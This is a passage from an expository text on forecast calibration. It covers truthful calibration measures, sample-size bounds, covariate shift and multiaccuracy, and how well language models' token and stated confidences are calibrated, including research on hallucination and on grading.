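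Day-by-day forecasting is harder. Haghtalab and colleagues proposed computing the smooth calibration error on a random half of the days and averaging over the possible halves. A strategic forecaster then doesn't know which past errors will count, so she can't reliably cancel them. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible. But this measure gives no useful guarantee to people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that a complete measure can't both give such a guarantee and be truthful in every case, even approximately. The conflict arises because some decisions change when a forecast crosses a threshold. If the actual probabilities vary with a little random noise, they rarely fall exactly on a threshold, and Qiao and Zhao's measure then gives decision-makers a useful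 guarantee and is approximately truthful.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues showed in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (August 2026) that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. To see why for measures that ignore the order of the days, suppose there are $n$ toss-up days, followed by $n$ days on which rain is certain. If all the toss-up days happen to be dry, an honest forecaster has said 0.5 on $n$ days without rain, so her record on those days is poorly calibrated. If she kept saying 0.5 on the wet days, her record would be perfect, because it would have rained on half the days she said 0.5.

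That temptation arises with probability $2^{-n}$, which is less than one in a million for 20 toss-up days. Gokul and colleagues show how to measure error so that the advantage of dishonesty is almost that small in general. They start with the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, and add a small multiple of the squared loss. An honest forecaster's expected error is then the lowest possible expected error multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows.

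## From tested cases to new inputs

An examiner can test calibration only on cases whose outcomes she knows, but people need forecasts for cases whose outcomes they don't know yet. A good test result is a reason to trust new forecasts only if the tested cases are typical of the population they came from and the new cases are similar enough to that population.

### Reading a calibration test

A *reliability diagram* is the usual way to show the results of a test. It has one point for each forecast value, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the frequency of the event given that forecast on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The pressure forecaster's two points lie on it, but the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 has points at heights of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively.

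Many learned forecasters rarely repeat a forecast, so the examiner groups nearby forecasts into bins and plots one point per bin. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 contains equally many forecasts of 0.65 and 0.75, and the event happens in 75% of the cases marked 0.65 and 65% of those marked 0.75. The average forecast and the frequency are both 0.7, so the binned error is zero, although every forecast is off by 0.1. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) cites proofs that binning underestimates the calibration error of forecasters with continuous outputs. Narrow bins can show errors that don't exist, because each contains few cases and chance alone moves its frequency away from the forecast.

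The size of this chance error is easy to calculate. If the event has a frequency of 70% in the population, its frequency in a random sample of 100 cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046.$$

If events forecast at 0.7 have a true probability of 0.7, about 95% of samples of 100 independent cases will show a frequency between 61% and 79%. A forecaster who says 0.7 when the right value is 0.65 will usually also get a frequency in that range. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,100 cases, all with the same forecast.

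Sorting cases by side information quickly leaves few in each group. Suppose an examiner has 1,024 cases with the forecast 0.7 and sorts them by yes-or-no facts, each of which splits every group in half. After ten such facts, each group contains one case.

| Facts used | Groups | Cases in each group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.057 |
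| 6 | 64 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 256 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.46 |

After ten facts, the frequency in each group is either 0 or 1, and comparing it with 0.7 is pointless.

The same shortage limits training. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares how many examples a program needs to reduce its calibration error to $\varepsilon$. For ordinary calibration, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ are enough, because the program can estimate the overall frequency and always forecast that. A fixed collection of $k$ groups divides the population into at most $2^k$ cells, and estimating the frequencies in all of them takes about $2^k\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples. But if the number of groups may grow, even very slowly, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the requirement rises to the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ given earlier for multicalibration, and no method can do better. For an error of 0.01, that is a million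 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The example behind this limit has about $1/\varepsilon$ inputs in a row, and the frequency of the event never falls from one input to the next. The groups prevent the program from pooling neighbouring inputs, so it has to estimate about $1/\varepsilon$ separate frequencies, each of which takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples.

### How often a sample misleads

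Höltgen uses a counting argument to show why a good record is evidence about a larger population. Take a population of forecasts and their outcomes, and let the average calibration error be the mean of $p_i - y_i$. Of all the possible samples of $d$ cases, the share whose average error is smaller than the population's by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This is a version of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how often a sample's average differs from its population's average by at least a given amount. Suppose the forecasts in the population are 0.2 too high on average. A sample with an average error of less than 0.05 is then off by at least 0.15. At most $e^{-2.25}$, or about 10.5%, of samples of 200 cases are like this (Höltgen writes "less than 10%"). For samples of 500 cases, the bound is about 0.4%.

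The true shares are often much smaller than the bound, because it allows $p_i - y_i$ to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If all the forecasts are the same number, the error can take only two values, one unit apart, so Hoeffding's inequality gives $e^{-2d\varepsilon^2}$. For 200 cases, this is about one in 8,000.

Höltgen points out that the forecasts can come from different methods. If a weather service, a doctor and a bank are each calibrated over many cases, the pool of all their forecasts is calibrated too, and most large samples from that pool are nearly calibrated. A person who relies on many sources for different decisions can expect roughly as many events as the forecasts predict, provided that the forecasts she uses are like a random sample from the pool.

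The argument doesn't require true probabilities or independent outcomes, because it only counts samples. But we can't tell by counting whether a particular sample is one of the misleading ones. Users care about future days, which haven't been tested. If we take the weather of the next ten years as the population, this year's record is a very special sample from it. To treat it as typical, we must assume that whatever determined which days we could test was unrelated to the forecaster's errors.

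In 1947, the philosopher Donald Williams used similar reasoning to defend induction in general. Höltgen is more modest. He assumes that a method calibrated on some past sets will be calibrated on similar future sets, and shows that this is reasonable when the past and future sets are like draws from one population. He says he isn't offering a justification of induction that holds before all experience.

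The bound also doesn't give the probability that a forecaster who passes is good. Suppose 100 forecasters each have an average error of 0.2, another has no error, and each is tested on 200 cases. The bound allows about ten of the bad forecasters to pass, so most of those who pass could be bad. How much a good result should reassure us depends partly on how common good forecasters were before the test.

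### All forecast values at once

An average error near zero is a weak result, since even the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 achieves it. A useful bound has to cover every forecast value and every group at the same time.

For a single group with $N$ cases, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sample frequency differs from the population frequency by $t$ or more at $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. With $B$ groups, the probability that this happens in at least one of them can't exceed the sum, $2Be^{-2Nt^2}$. Setting the sum equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

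$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample frequencies in all $B$ groups are then within $t$ of the population frequencies. The groups may overlap, but the examiner has to choose them without looking at the outcomes she tests them on. For $\delta = 0.05$, the margins are as follows.

| Groups | Margin with 100 cases in each | Margin with 1,000 cases in each |
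|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Checking a thousand groups instead of one does not even double the margin, as long as each group still has enough cases.

Such bounds are cautious. If we treat the 1,000 days of weather as a random sample and group the pressure forecaster's days by forecast and place, we get four groups of 250 days and a margin of 0.101. In every group, the frequency of rain differs from the forecast by 0.1, which is just within the margin, so the bound doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. An exact calculation shows that it is. If the true frequency on coastal days marked 0.7 were 70%, the probability of 200 or more rainy days out of 250 would be less than one in a thousand.

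Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all groups at once and uses the variance of the observed outcomes, which gives a smaller margin for rare events. With ten groups, the margin for a group with 1,000 cases and an observed frequency of 1% is 0.03, compared with 0.05 from the formula above. At a frequency of 70%, the formula above gives the smaller margin. They also give a wider margin for examiners who keep collecting cases until they are satisfied, because the ordinary bound is invalid in that situation.

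The same mathematics gives a guarantee for forecasts made by binning. The engineer uses some held-out cases to set the edges of the bins, so that each bin contains about the same number of cases, and other held-out cases to find the frequency of the event in each bin. If the program then uses the frequency in a bin as its forecast for each new case from the same population that falls in that bin, its forecasts are calibrated to within the margin with high probability, whatever the relation between inputs and outcomes.

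### Why no test can certify every input

No similar guarantee exists for pointwise calibration when inputs never repeat. Roth and colleagues' example of two worlds, one of chance and one of outcomes fixed in advance, shows why. Suppose a forecaster always predicts 0.7. In the first world, the event has a 70% chance at every input. In the second, it happens at a fixed, randomly chosen 70% of the inputs. A sample looks the same in both worlds, because the event happens at 70% of new inputs whatever the earlier outcomes were. But the forecaster is pointwise calibrated only in the first world. In the second, it is off by 0.3 at inputs where the event happens and by 0.7 at the rest.

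*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a similar result for real-valued outcomes such as temperature. If a forecaster passes a test with some probability in one world, there is another world in which the forecaster is badly wrong at almost every input and passes with at least that probability. So no learning method can guarantee pointwise calibration without assumptions, because the method and its guarantee would together be a test.

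Giving a range of probabilities at each input instead of a single number doesn't help much, as Barber (2020) shows in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* Suppose a method gives an interval that contains the frequency at a new input at least 90% of the time, in every possible world. Barber proves that, if inputs never repeat, the interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. In the world where outcomes are fixed in advance, the frequency at an input is the same as the outcome, so an interval that contains the frequency also contains the outcome. The two worlds can't be told apart from the data, so the intervals must also contain the outcome at least 90% of the time in the other world.

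An interval that so often contains 0 or 1 can't be narrow. If the event has a frequency of 70% at every input, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 0.83, and more data doesn't lower that minimum. For an event with a frequency of 2%, the minimum is 0.1, since an interval that includes 0 contains the outcome 98% of the time.

Repeated inputs change this. Suppose two independent cases have the same input $x$, the frequency there is $p(x)$, and their outcomes are $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Then

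$$E\big[(Y_1 - f(x))(Y_2 - f(x))\big] = (p(x) - f(x))^2,$$

so each pair gives an estimate, though a very noisy one, of the forecaster's squared error at that input. For the forecaster that always says 0.7, the product averages zero in the world of 70% chances and 0.21 in the world of fixed outcomes.

In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) build intervals from such repeats and work out how many are necessary. If there are $M$ equally common inputs, a sample of $n$ cases contains about $n^2/(2M)$ matching pairs. Narrow intervals are possible only if $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$, and the best possible width is then proportional to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. A sample of 10,000 cases from a million inputs contains about 50 matching pairs. We can learn something from these pairs about the other inputs too, even though 99% of the inputs never appear in the sample.

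The other remedy is to assume that similar inputs have similar frequencies, so that cases with similar inputs can be used in place of repeated cases with the same input. If each input consists of $d$ numbers and the frequency changes at no more than a certain rate as they vary, the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 10,000 cases when $d = 2$ and a trillion when $d = 10$. The assumption is also hard to check, because we cannot tell from the data how smoothly the frequency varies between the observed inputs.

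This limit also applies to ordinary calibration if the forecaster never repeats a number, because each forecast is then an input that occurs once. Gupta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling and logistic scaling, which never give two different forecasts the same label, can't guarantee calibration in every possible world, even with unlimited data. These methods can still work well in practice, where the frequency usually varies smoothly with the forecast, but their success depends on an assumption of this kind. Binning doesn't require such an assumption.

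Allen and colleagues use this difference by conditioning on the forecast rather than the inputs. Suppose a bin contains 99 past days, 70 of them wet, and a new day falls into it. The frequency of wet days in the bin will then be 0.70 if the new day is dry and 0.71 if it is wet. If the 100 days are exchangeable, the new day is equally likely to be any of them, so the frequency that counts its actual outcome is a calibrated forecast. The forecaster can't know beforehand which of the two that is, but can announce the range from 0.70 to 0.71. With only four past days in the bin, the range would be 0.2 wide.

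### What randomised forecasts achieve

Zhao and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by letting the forecaster randomise. To forecast a temperature, the forecaster uses the input together with a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. The goal is for the percentile at which the actual temperature falls in the forecast distribution to be evenly spread between 0 and 100 at every input. This spread now includes the variation from drawing $r$.

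The forecaster meets this goal if the actual temperature always falls at the percentile that matches $r$. For instance, when $r = 0.3$, the forecast should put 30% of its probability below the temperature that occurs. An examiner can check this from ordinary cases, without needing any input to occur twice, because each case has its own temperature and $r$.

But a forecaster can also pass without using any information about the weather, by putting a share $r$ of the probability below every possible temperature and the rest above, much like the forecaster who names 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten. Zhao and colleagues therefore train their forecasters on a weighted mixture of this condition and the logarithmic loss, which penalizes vague forecasts. In predictions of crime rates in American communities, giving the condition more weight improved calibration on the worst fifth of the test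 cases but made the forecasts vaguer. Recalibrating an ordinary forecaster after training improved its overall calibration but did little for the worst groups.

They also simulated a bank whose customers know when it overestimates their creditworthiness. The bank did better with randomised forecasts when unqualified customers exploited its mistakes, and worse when customers applied at random. This fits what randomising guarantees, since it removes errors that other people could predict but doesn't reveal the distribution of outcomes at any input. Each customer gets one random forecast, and the guarantee would no longer hold if she asked for many and averaged them. Zhao and colleagues say their method is most useful when the input almost determines the outcome.

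### A different mix of cases

So far the new cases have come from the same population as the tested ones. Now suppose that 90% of next year's days are coastal, and that low and high pressure remain equally common in each place. The pressure forecaster's coastal and inland errors no longer cancel, and it will rain on 78% of the days marked 0.7 and 38% of those marked 0.3. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the frequency of the event at each input stays the same.

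Let $w(x)$ be the new share of input $x$ divided by its old share. Here it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for coastal days and 0.2 for inland days. The new frequency among cases with forecast $v$ is a weighted average over the old population:

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v) = \frac{E[w(X)\,Y \mid f(X)=v]}{E[w(X) \mid f(X)=v]}.$$

If the forecaster was calibrated in the old population, subtracting $v$ from both sides gives

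$$P_{\text{new}}(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v) - v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w(X),\,Y \mid f(X)=v)}{E[w(X) \mid f(X)=v]}.$$

The covariance is positive if, among cases with the same forecast, the event is more frequent in those that become more common. For the days marked 0.7, the covariance is (1.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6)/2 − 0.7 = 0.08 and the denominator is 1, so the event's frequency rises from 70% to 78%.

A forecaster stays calibrated exactly when this covariance is zero at every forecast value. The covariance is zero if $w$ depends only on the forecast, as when low pressure becomes more common to the same extent in both places. It is also zero if the forecaster is calibrated given some side information $G$ and $w$ depends only on $G$ and the forecast. The place forecaster and the full forecaster are both calibrated given place, so they stay calibrated when the share of coastal days changes.

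Conversely, a forecaster that is miscalibrated in some group will be miscalibrated on a population made up entirely of that group. Only a pointwise calibrated forecaster stays calibrated under every change in the mix of inputs, and no test can certify pointwise calibration when inputs don't repeat. So anyone who wants to protect against miscalibration on new populations has to decide which changes to prepare for.

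Someone who knows $w$ can repair the forecasts. Counting each past coastal day 1.8 times and each inland day 0.2 times gives weighted frequencies of 78% and 38%, which are the right forecasts for the new mix. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because the 500 days marked 0.7 now give an estimate about as accurate as 305 unweighted days would. Gupta and colleagues prove that weighting works for binned forecasts if $w$ always lies between two positive limits, $L$ and $U$, but their margin of error grows like $(U/L)^2$, which is 81 in this example. If $w$ is unknown, an engineer can try to estimate it from the inputs of both populations, without any new outcomes. Weighting can't correct for kinds of day that are missing from the record.

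### Populations nobody has sampled yet

An engineer often doesn't know where people will use a forecaster. A hospital may publish a model that other hospitals, with different patients, adopt. The standard method estimates separate weights for each new population from its *propensity score*, the probability that a case with given inputs comes from the old population rather than the new one. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows that one forecaster, trained only on the old population, can do almost as well as the standard method for many new populations.

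They want to estimate the overall frequency of the event in the new population by averaging the forecasts there. Under covariate shift, the error of this estimate is

$$E_{\text{new}}[Y - f(X)] = E_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,(Y - f(X))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average error in the old population when each case is weighted by $w(X)$. The engineer can keep it to at most $\alpha$ without knowing $w$ by choosing a large collection of possible weight functions and training the forecaster until the weighted average error is at most $\alpha$ for every function in the collection. This condition is multiaccuracy with weights in place of groups. If $w$ is not in the collection but is close to some function $c$ that is, the error is at most $\alpha + E_{\text{old}}|w(X) - c(X)|$, because $|Y - f(X)|$ is at most 1.

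The place forecaster shows both the use and the limits of this result. In the year when 90% of days are coastal, its average forecast is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which matches the frequency of rain, while the pressure forecaster's average stays at 0.5. But if instead 90% of days in both places had low pressure, it would rain on 66% of days, and the place forecaster's average would be only 0.5.

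Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys of about 20,000 adults each. The 15-year death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, mainly because they sampled different kinds of people. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the first survey, adjusted it to be multiaccurate, and used it to estimate death rates in the second. The last four columns of the table show the errors in percentage points.

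| People in the second survey | Actual death rate | First survey's rate | Propensity weights | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The correction halved the overall error but made the estimate worse for the oldest people. An error of 1.8 points is also large for young adults, of whom only 2.2% died.

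In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used about 31,000 online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in 2014 in target populations that they made increasingly different from the people interviewed. The error stayed low for a forecaster corrected with linear functions of the inputs. A forecaster corrected with decision trees did well when the difference between the populations followed a decision tree and poorly when it followed a logistic curve. The choice of collection therefore matters in practice as well as in the theorem. Propensity weighting was nearly unbiased even for extreme differences, but its estimates varied widely from sample to sample.

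*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to measuring how common something is. A researcher might have a language model classify political texts from several countries and then estimate what share are about some topic. The usual corrections assume that the model's error rates are the same in every country. In a simulation, these methods' bias grew with the difference between the populations, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also reduced the bias considerably for texts from four countries and for employment rates across American states. Linder and colleagues warn that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the new populations may differ.

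A forecaster can get the overall frequency right without being calibrated. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from overall frequencies to individual predictions and their uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration can carry over to a new population. By the equation above, a forecaster that is calibrated at forecast $v$ within a group $S$ of the new population must have a small error in the old population when each case in $S$ with that forecast is weighted by $w(X)$. The collection therefore has to include combinations of groups and weights, which makes it much larger.

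### When the frequencies themselves change

Suppose the sea grows warmer and it now rains on 90% of coastal days with low pressure instead of 80%. The full forecaster was pointwise calibrated on the record, but its forecasts for those days are now 0.1 too low. Reweighting can't correct this, because every coastal low-pressure day in the record dates from when the frequency was 80%. Observing the new inputs doesn't help either, since coastal days with low pressure may be as common as before.

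Suppose an engineer has inputs and outcomes from the old population but only inputs from the new one. Unless she assumes some link between the old outcome frequencies and the new ones, her data would look the same whatever the new frequencies were. No method can then determine the new frequencies from these data, or even detect that they have changed. The methods that stay calibrated on any sequence of days avoid this problem only because they receive each day's outcome before making the next forecast.

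Whether the frequencies of outcomes given the inputs have changed, or only the mix of inputs, depends on which inputs are recorded. In the earlier wind example, if the share of coastal low-pressure days with sea winds rises from 50% to 80%, the frequency of rain on those days rises from 80% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. The frequency of rain given place and pressure has therefore changed. But if the wind is also recorded as an input, only the mix has changed, and a forecaster calibrated given the wind needs no correction.

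Adding inputs thus makes it more plausible that the frequencies at each input will stay the same. But it leaves fewer past cases at each input and makes it more likely that the new population contains combinations missing from the record. The engineer has to weigh these dangers using what she knows about the weather, because she can't learn from the old data which inputs will matter next year.

New outcomes can eventually reveal a change. If it rains on 18 of the next 20 coastal low-pressure days, a forecast of 0.8 still looks reasonable, since the count is only about 1.1 standard errors above the expected 16. If it rains on 90 of the next 100, the count is 2.5 standard errors above the expected 80, but by then people have relied on the wrong forecast a hundred times.

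## Calibration of language models on new kinds of question

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and people use it mostly by asking it questions. They ask about any subject, in any format and at any level of difficulty, so the questions rarely repeat and their mix keeps changing. A forecaster calibrated on old cases may therefore be miscalibrated on new ones. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving a model thousands of questions with known answers.

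### Three probabilities for one answer

A model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are calibrated if, in real text, the tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next 70% of the time. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the whole answer is a single token, so that token's probability is also the model's probability that the answer is right.

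Calibration is harder to test on open questions because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues put the same question to a model 50 times and group the answers by meaning. If 35 of them mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. They then test whether, among questions where the most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right 70% of the time. This is confidence calibration, since it checks only the most common answer.

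The model can also state a confidence in words, such as "I am 70% sure". The matching frequency is the share of answers given with that statement that are correct. The three numbers can differ. For example, a model could answer "Paris" 35 times out of 50 and add "95% sure" every time. Ordinary training applies a proper loss, the logarithmic loss, only to the token probabilities.

### Forecasting one's own success

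Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results from larger models at Anthropic. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But it also depended on the format of the questions. It became much worse on the same subjects when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely.

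They then trained the model to forecast, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were correct, the training target was in effect 2/3. The forecasts were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how accurate the forecasts were on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks. The *ranking score*, usually called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it can't, so random forecasts would score about 0.5.

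| Task | Ranking score, trivia only | Ranking score, four tasks | Squared loss, trivia only | Squared loss, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

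On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked the questions even better than it ranked trivia questions, but its squared loss was several times what it was after training on arithmetic. Its forecasts were in nearly the right order but at the wrong level. On the new tasks they were mostly too low, and for story completion they were low for every question. Training on four tasks instead of one improved calibration on the school maths problems, which were in neither training set, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on them.

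### How predicting text can calibrate answers

Language models aren't directly trained to give "Paris" in the right share of their answers, so their calibration over meanings needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that training finds any easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Making every wording of the answer slightly less likely would then lower the logarithmic loss, and training should find this adjustment if it is easy to learn.

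Because the adjustment has to begin with the first token, before the answer exists, it is easy only if the model can already predict which answer it is likely to reach. The model can do this when asked for the capital of France, but for a long calculation it usually can't until it has written out the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the link between calibration and such adjustments also holds for answers grouped by meaning. They rely on weaker theorems and a plausible assumption for the claim that training finds the easy adjustments.

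Their theory predicts that *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons step by step, or after *post-training*, when developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of penalising bad probabilities.

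The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters, which got far fewer answers right. When base models reasoned step by step about maths, their confidence was too low. On school problems the most common answer was almost always correct, but its share of the 50 answers was well below 100%. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

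OpenAI had reported the same effect of post-training in 2023 for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly worse afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model and the second was trained further on sample answers, both using logarithmic loss. These two were better calibrated than the third, whose training had also rewarded preferred answers over rejected ones.

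Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that temperature scaling with a single value, 2.5, largely corrected a post-trained model's calibration on three sets of questions. But a single temperature can work only if the model's errors go in the same direction on every set. In the later experiments, post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on a set made up mainly of competition problems, so making all their probabilities less extreme would improve calibration on the competition set but worsen it on school maths.

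Nakkiran and colleagues tested each of the four sets separately, so they measured calibration given the set. They didn't predict that calibration would hold for questions unlike the training text.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration on text makes some hallucinations unavoidable in a base model.

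Suppose that, in the training text, 80% of questions about someone's birthday get the correct date and 20% get "I don't know". If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the model cannot work out the date. Always replying "I don't know" would avoid errors, but the model would then give that reply more often than it appears in real text, and its loss would be higher. To match the text, it has to give a date about 80% of the time, with its guesses spread over the whole year, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

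The number of such people can be estimated from the training text itself. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is an estimate of how much remains unseen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta - \text{small terms},$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the text. The calibration gap $\delta$ compares the model's output with real text. It is the difference in how often each contains statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model with a small gap should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

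This theorem is about the probabilities of texts, so it doesn't prevent a model from stating calibrated confidence. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise be guessing departs from the frequencies in its training text, but is more honest as a result. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already pointed out that post-training reduces hallucinations but makes calibration somewhat worse. Poor token calibration in a post-trained model is therefore not always a defect.

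According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations survive post-training because of the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which beats admitting ignorance. They propose that each question state a threshold $t$, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

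$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right are worth giving. A single threshold checks only whether the model's confidence falls on the correct side of it. Confidence of 0.5 and of 0.1 both lead to "I don't know" at $t = 0.9$, so testing the whole scale takes several thresholds.

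### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also apply a proper loss to the stated confidence itself. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using about 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a certain type of cell. The model is given up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers took the hypotheses from drug effects, gene-editing screens and human genetics, and chose them so that half were true in each field.

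Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had ranking scores of 0.737 and 0.752, but their squared loss was no better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. Their probabilities were too low on the whole. This may partly reflect the artificial mix of true and false hypotheses, since a model that starts from a low base rate for hypotheses of this kind will give low probabilities. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

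Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model with a reward of 1 minus the squared loss, and its smooth calibration error fell to 0.032. They trained another version, with an added output for the probability, on logarithmic loss. It reached a squared loss of 0.177 and a ranking score of 0.820 but was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.066.

The second version was also trained on two of the fields and tested on the third, to see whether the training carried over. Calibration carried over, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. The model kept between 26% and 70% of its performance on squared loss, depending on the field. The calibration result is weaker evidence for calibration on new topics than it seems, because the third field had the same format and the same 50% share of true hypotheses, so a forecaster that had learned only to say 0.5 would also have been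 calibrated.

A conditional test also measured how the models update their probabilities. Among cases with the same starting probability, if a new result doubles the model's odds on a hypothesis, the odds that the hypothesis is true should also double. The models generally changed their probabilities more than the outcomes justified. The version trained on squared loss came closest to passing.

*CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. Of the methods compared, it had the lowest expected calibration error on graduate-level science and trivia question sets outside the training data, for models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that models often get wrong, the method improved calibration but made confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

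### Harder questions

Without special training, models differ a good deal in how well their stated confidence is calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave models 200 four-option questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, 82.7%, but its smooth calibration error was 0.115, about twice the 0.059 of Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had almost no relation to whether its answers were right. These figures pool all the questions, so errors on different subjects could cancel out.

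Questions that nobody has answered are a more severe test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), a leading model picked open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis and stated its chance of settling each. Its forecasts for 87 problems averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. The forecasts were too high in all five ranges checked, and their average squared loss was 0.351. Always forecasting 0.5 would have lowered the loss to 0.25, and always forecasting 0.1 would have lowered it to about 0.09.

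Yet the ranking score was 0.714, so the model's forecasts would still help someone decide which problems to try first. As with arithmetic in the 2022 experiments, the forecasts kept some of their ranking accuracy on a new kind of question, but their average level was wrong. The model trained on trivia was too cautious about arithmetic, while the newer one was far too optimistic about open conjectures, so the first result could not have shown how to correct the second. Some of the solved problems were closely linked and were solved by the same argument, so the nine successes carry less information than nine independent ones would.

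### Events after the end of training

A model's training data may contain the answers to old questions, so researchers test the model on questions about events after its *training cutoff*, the date of the latest text in that data.

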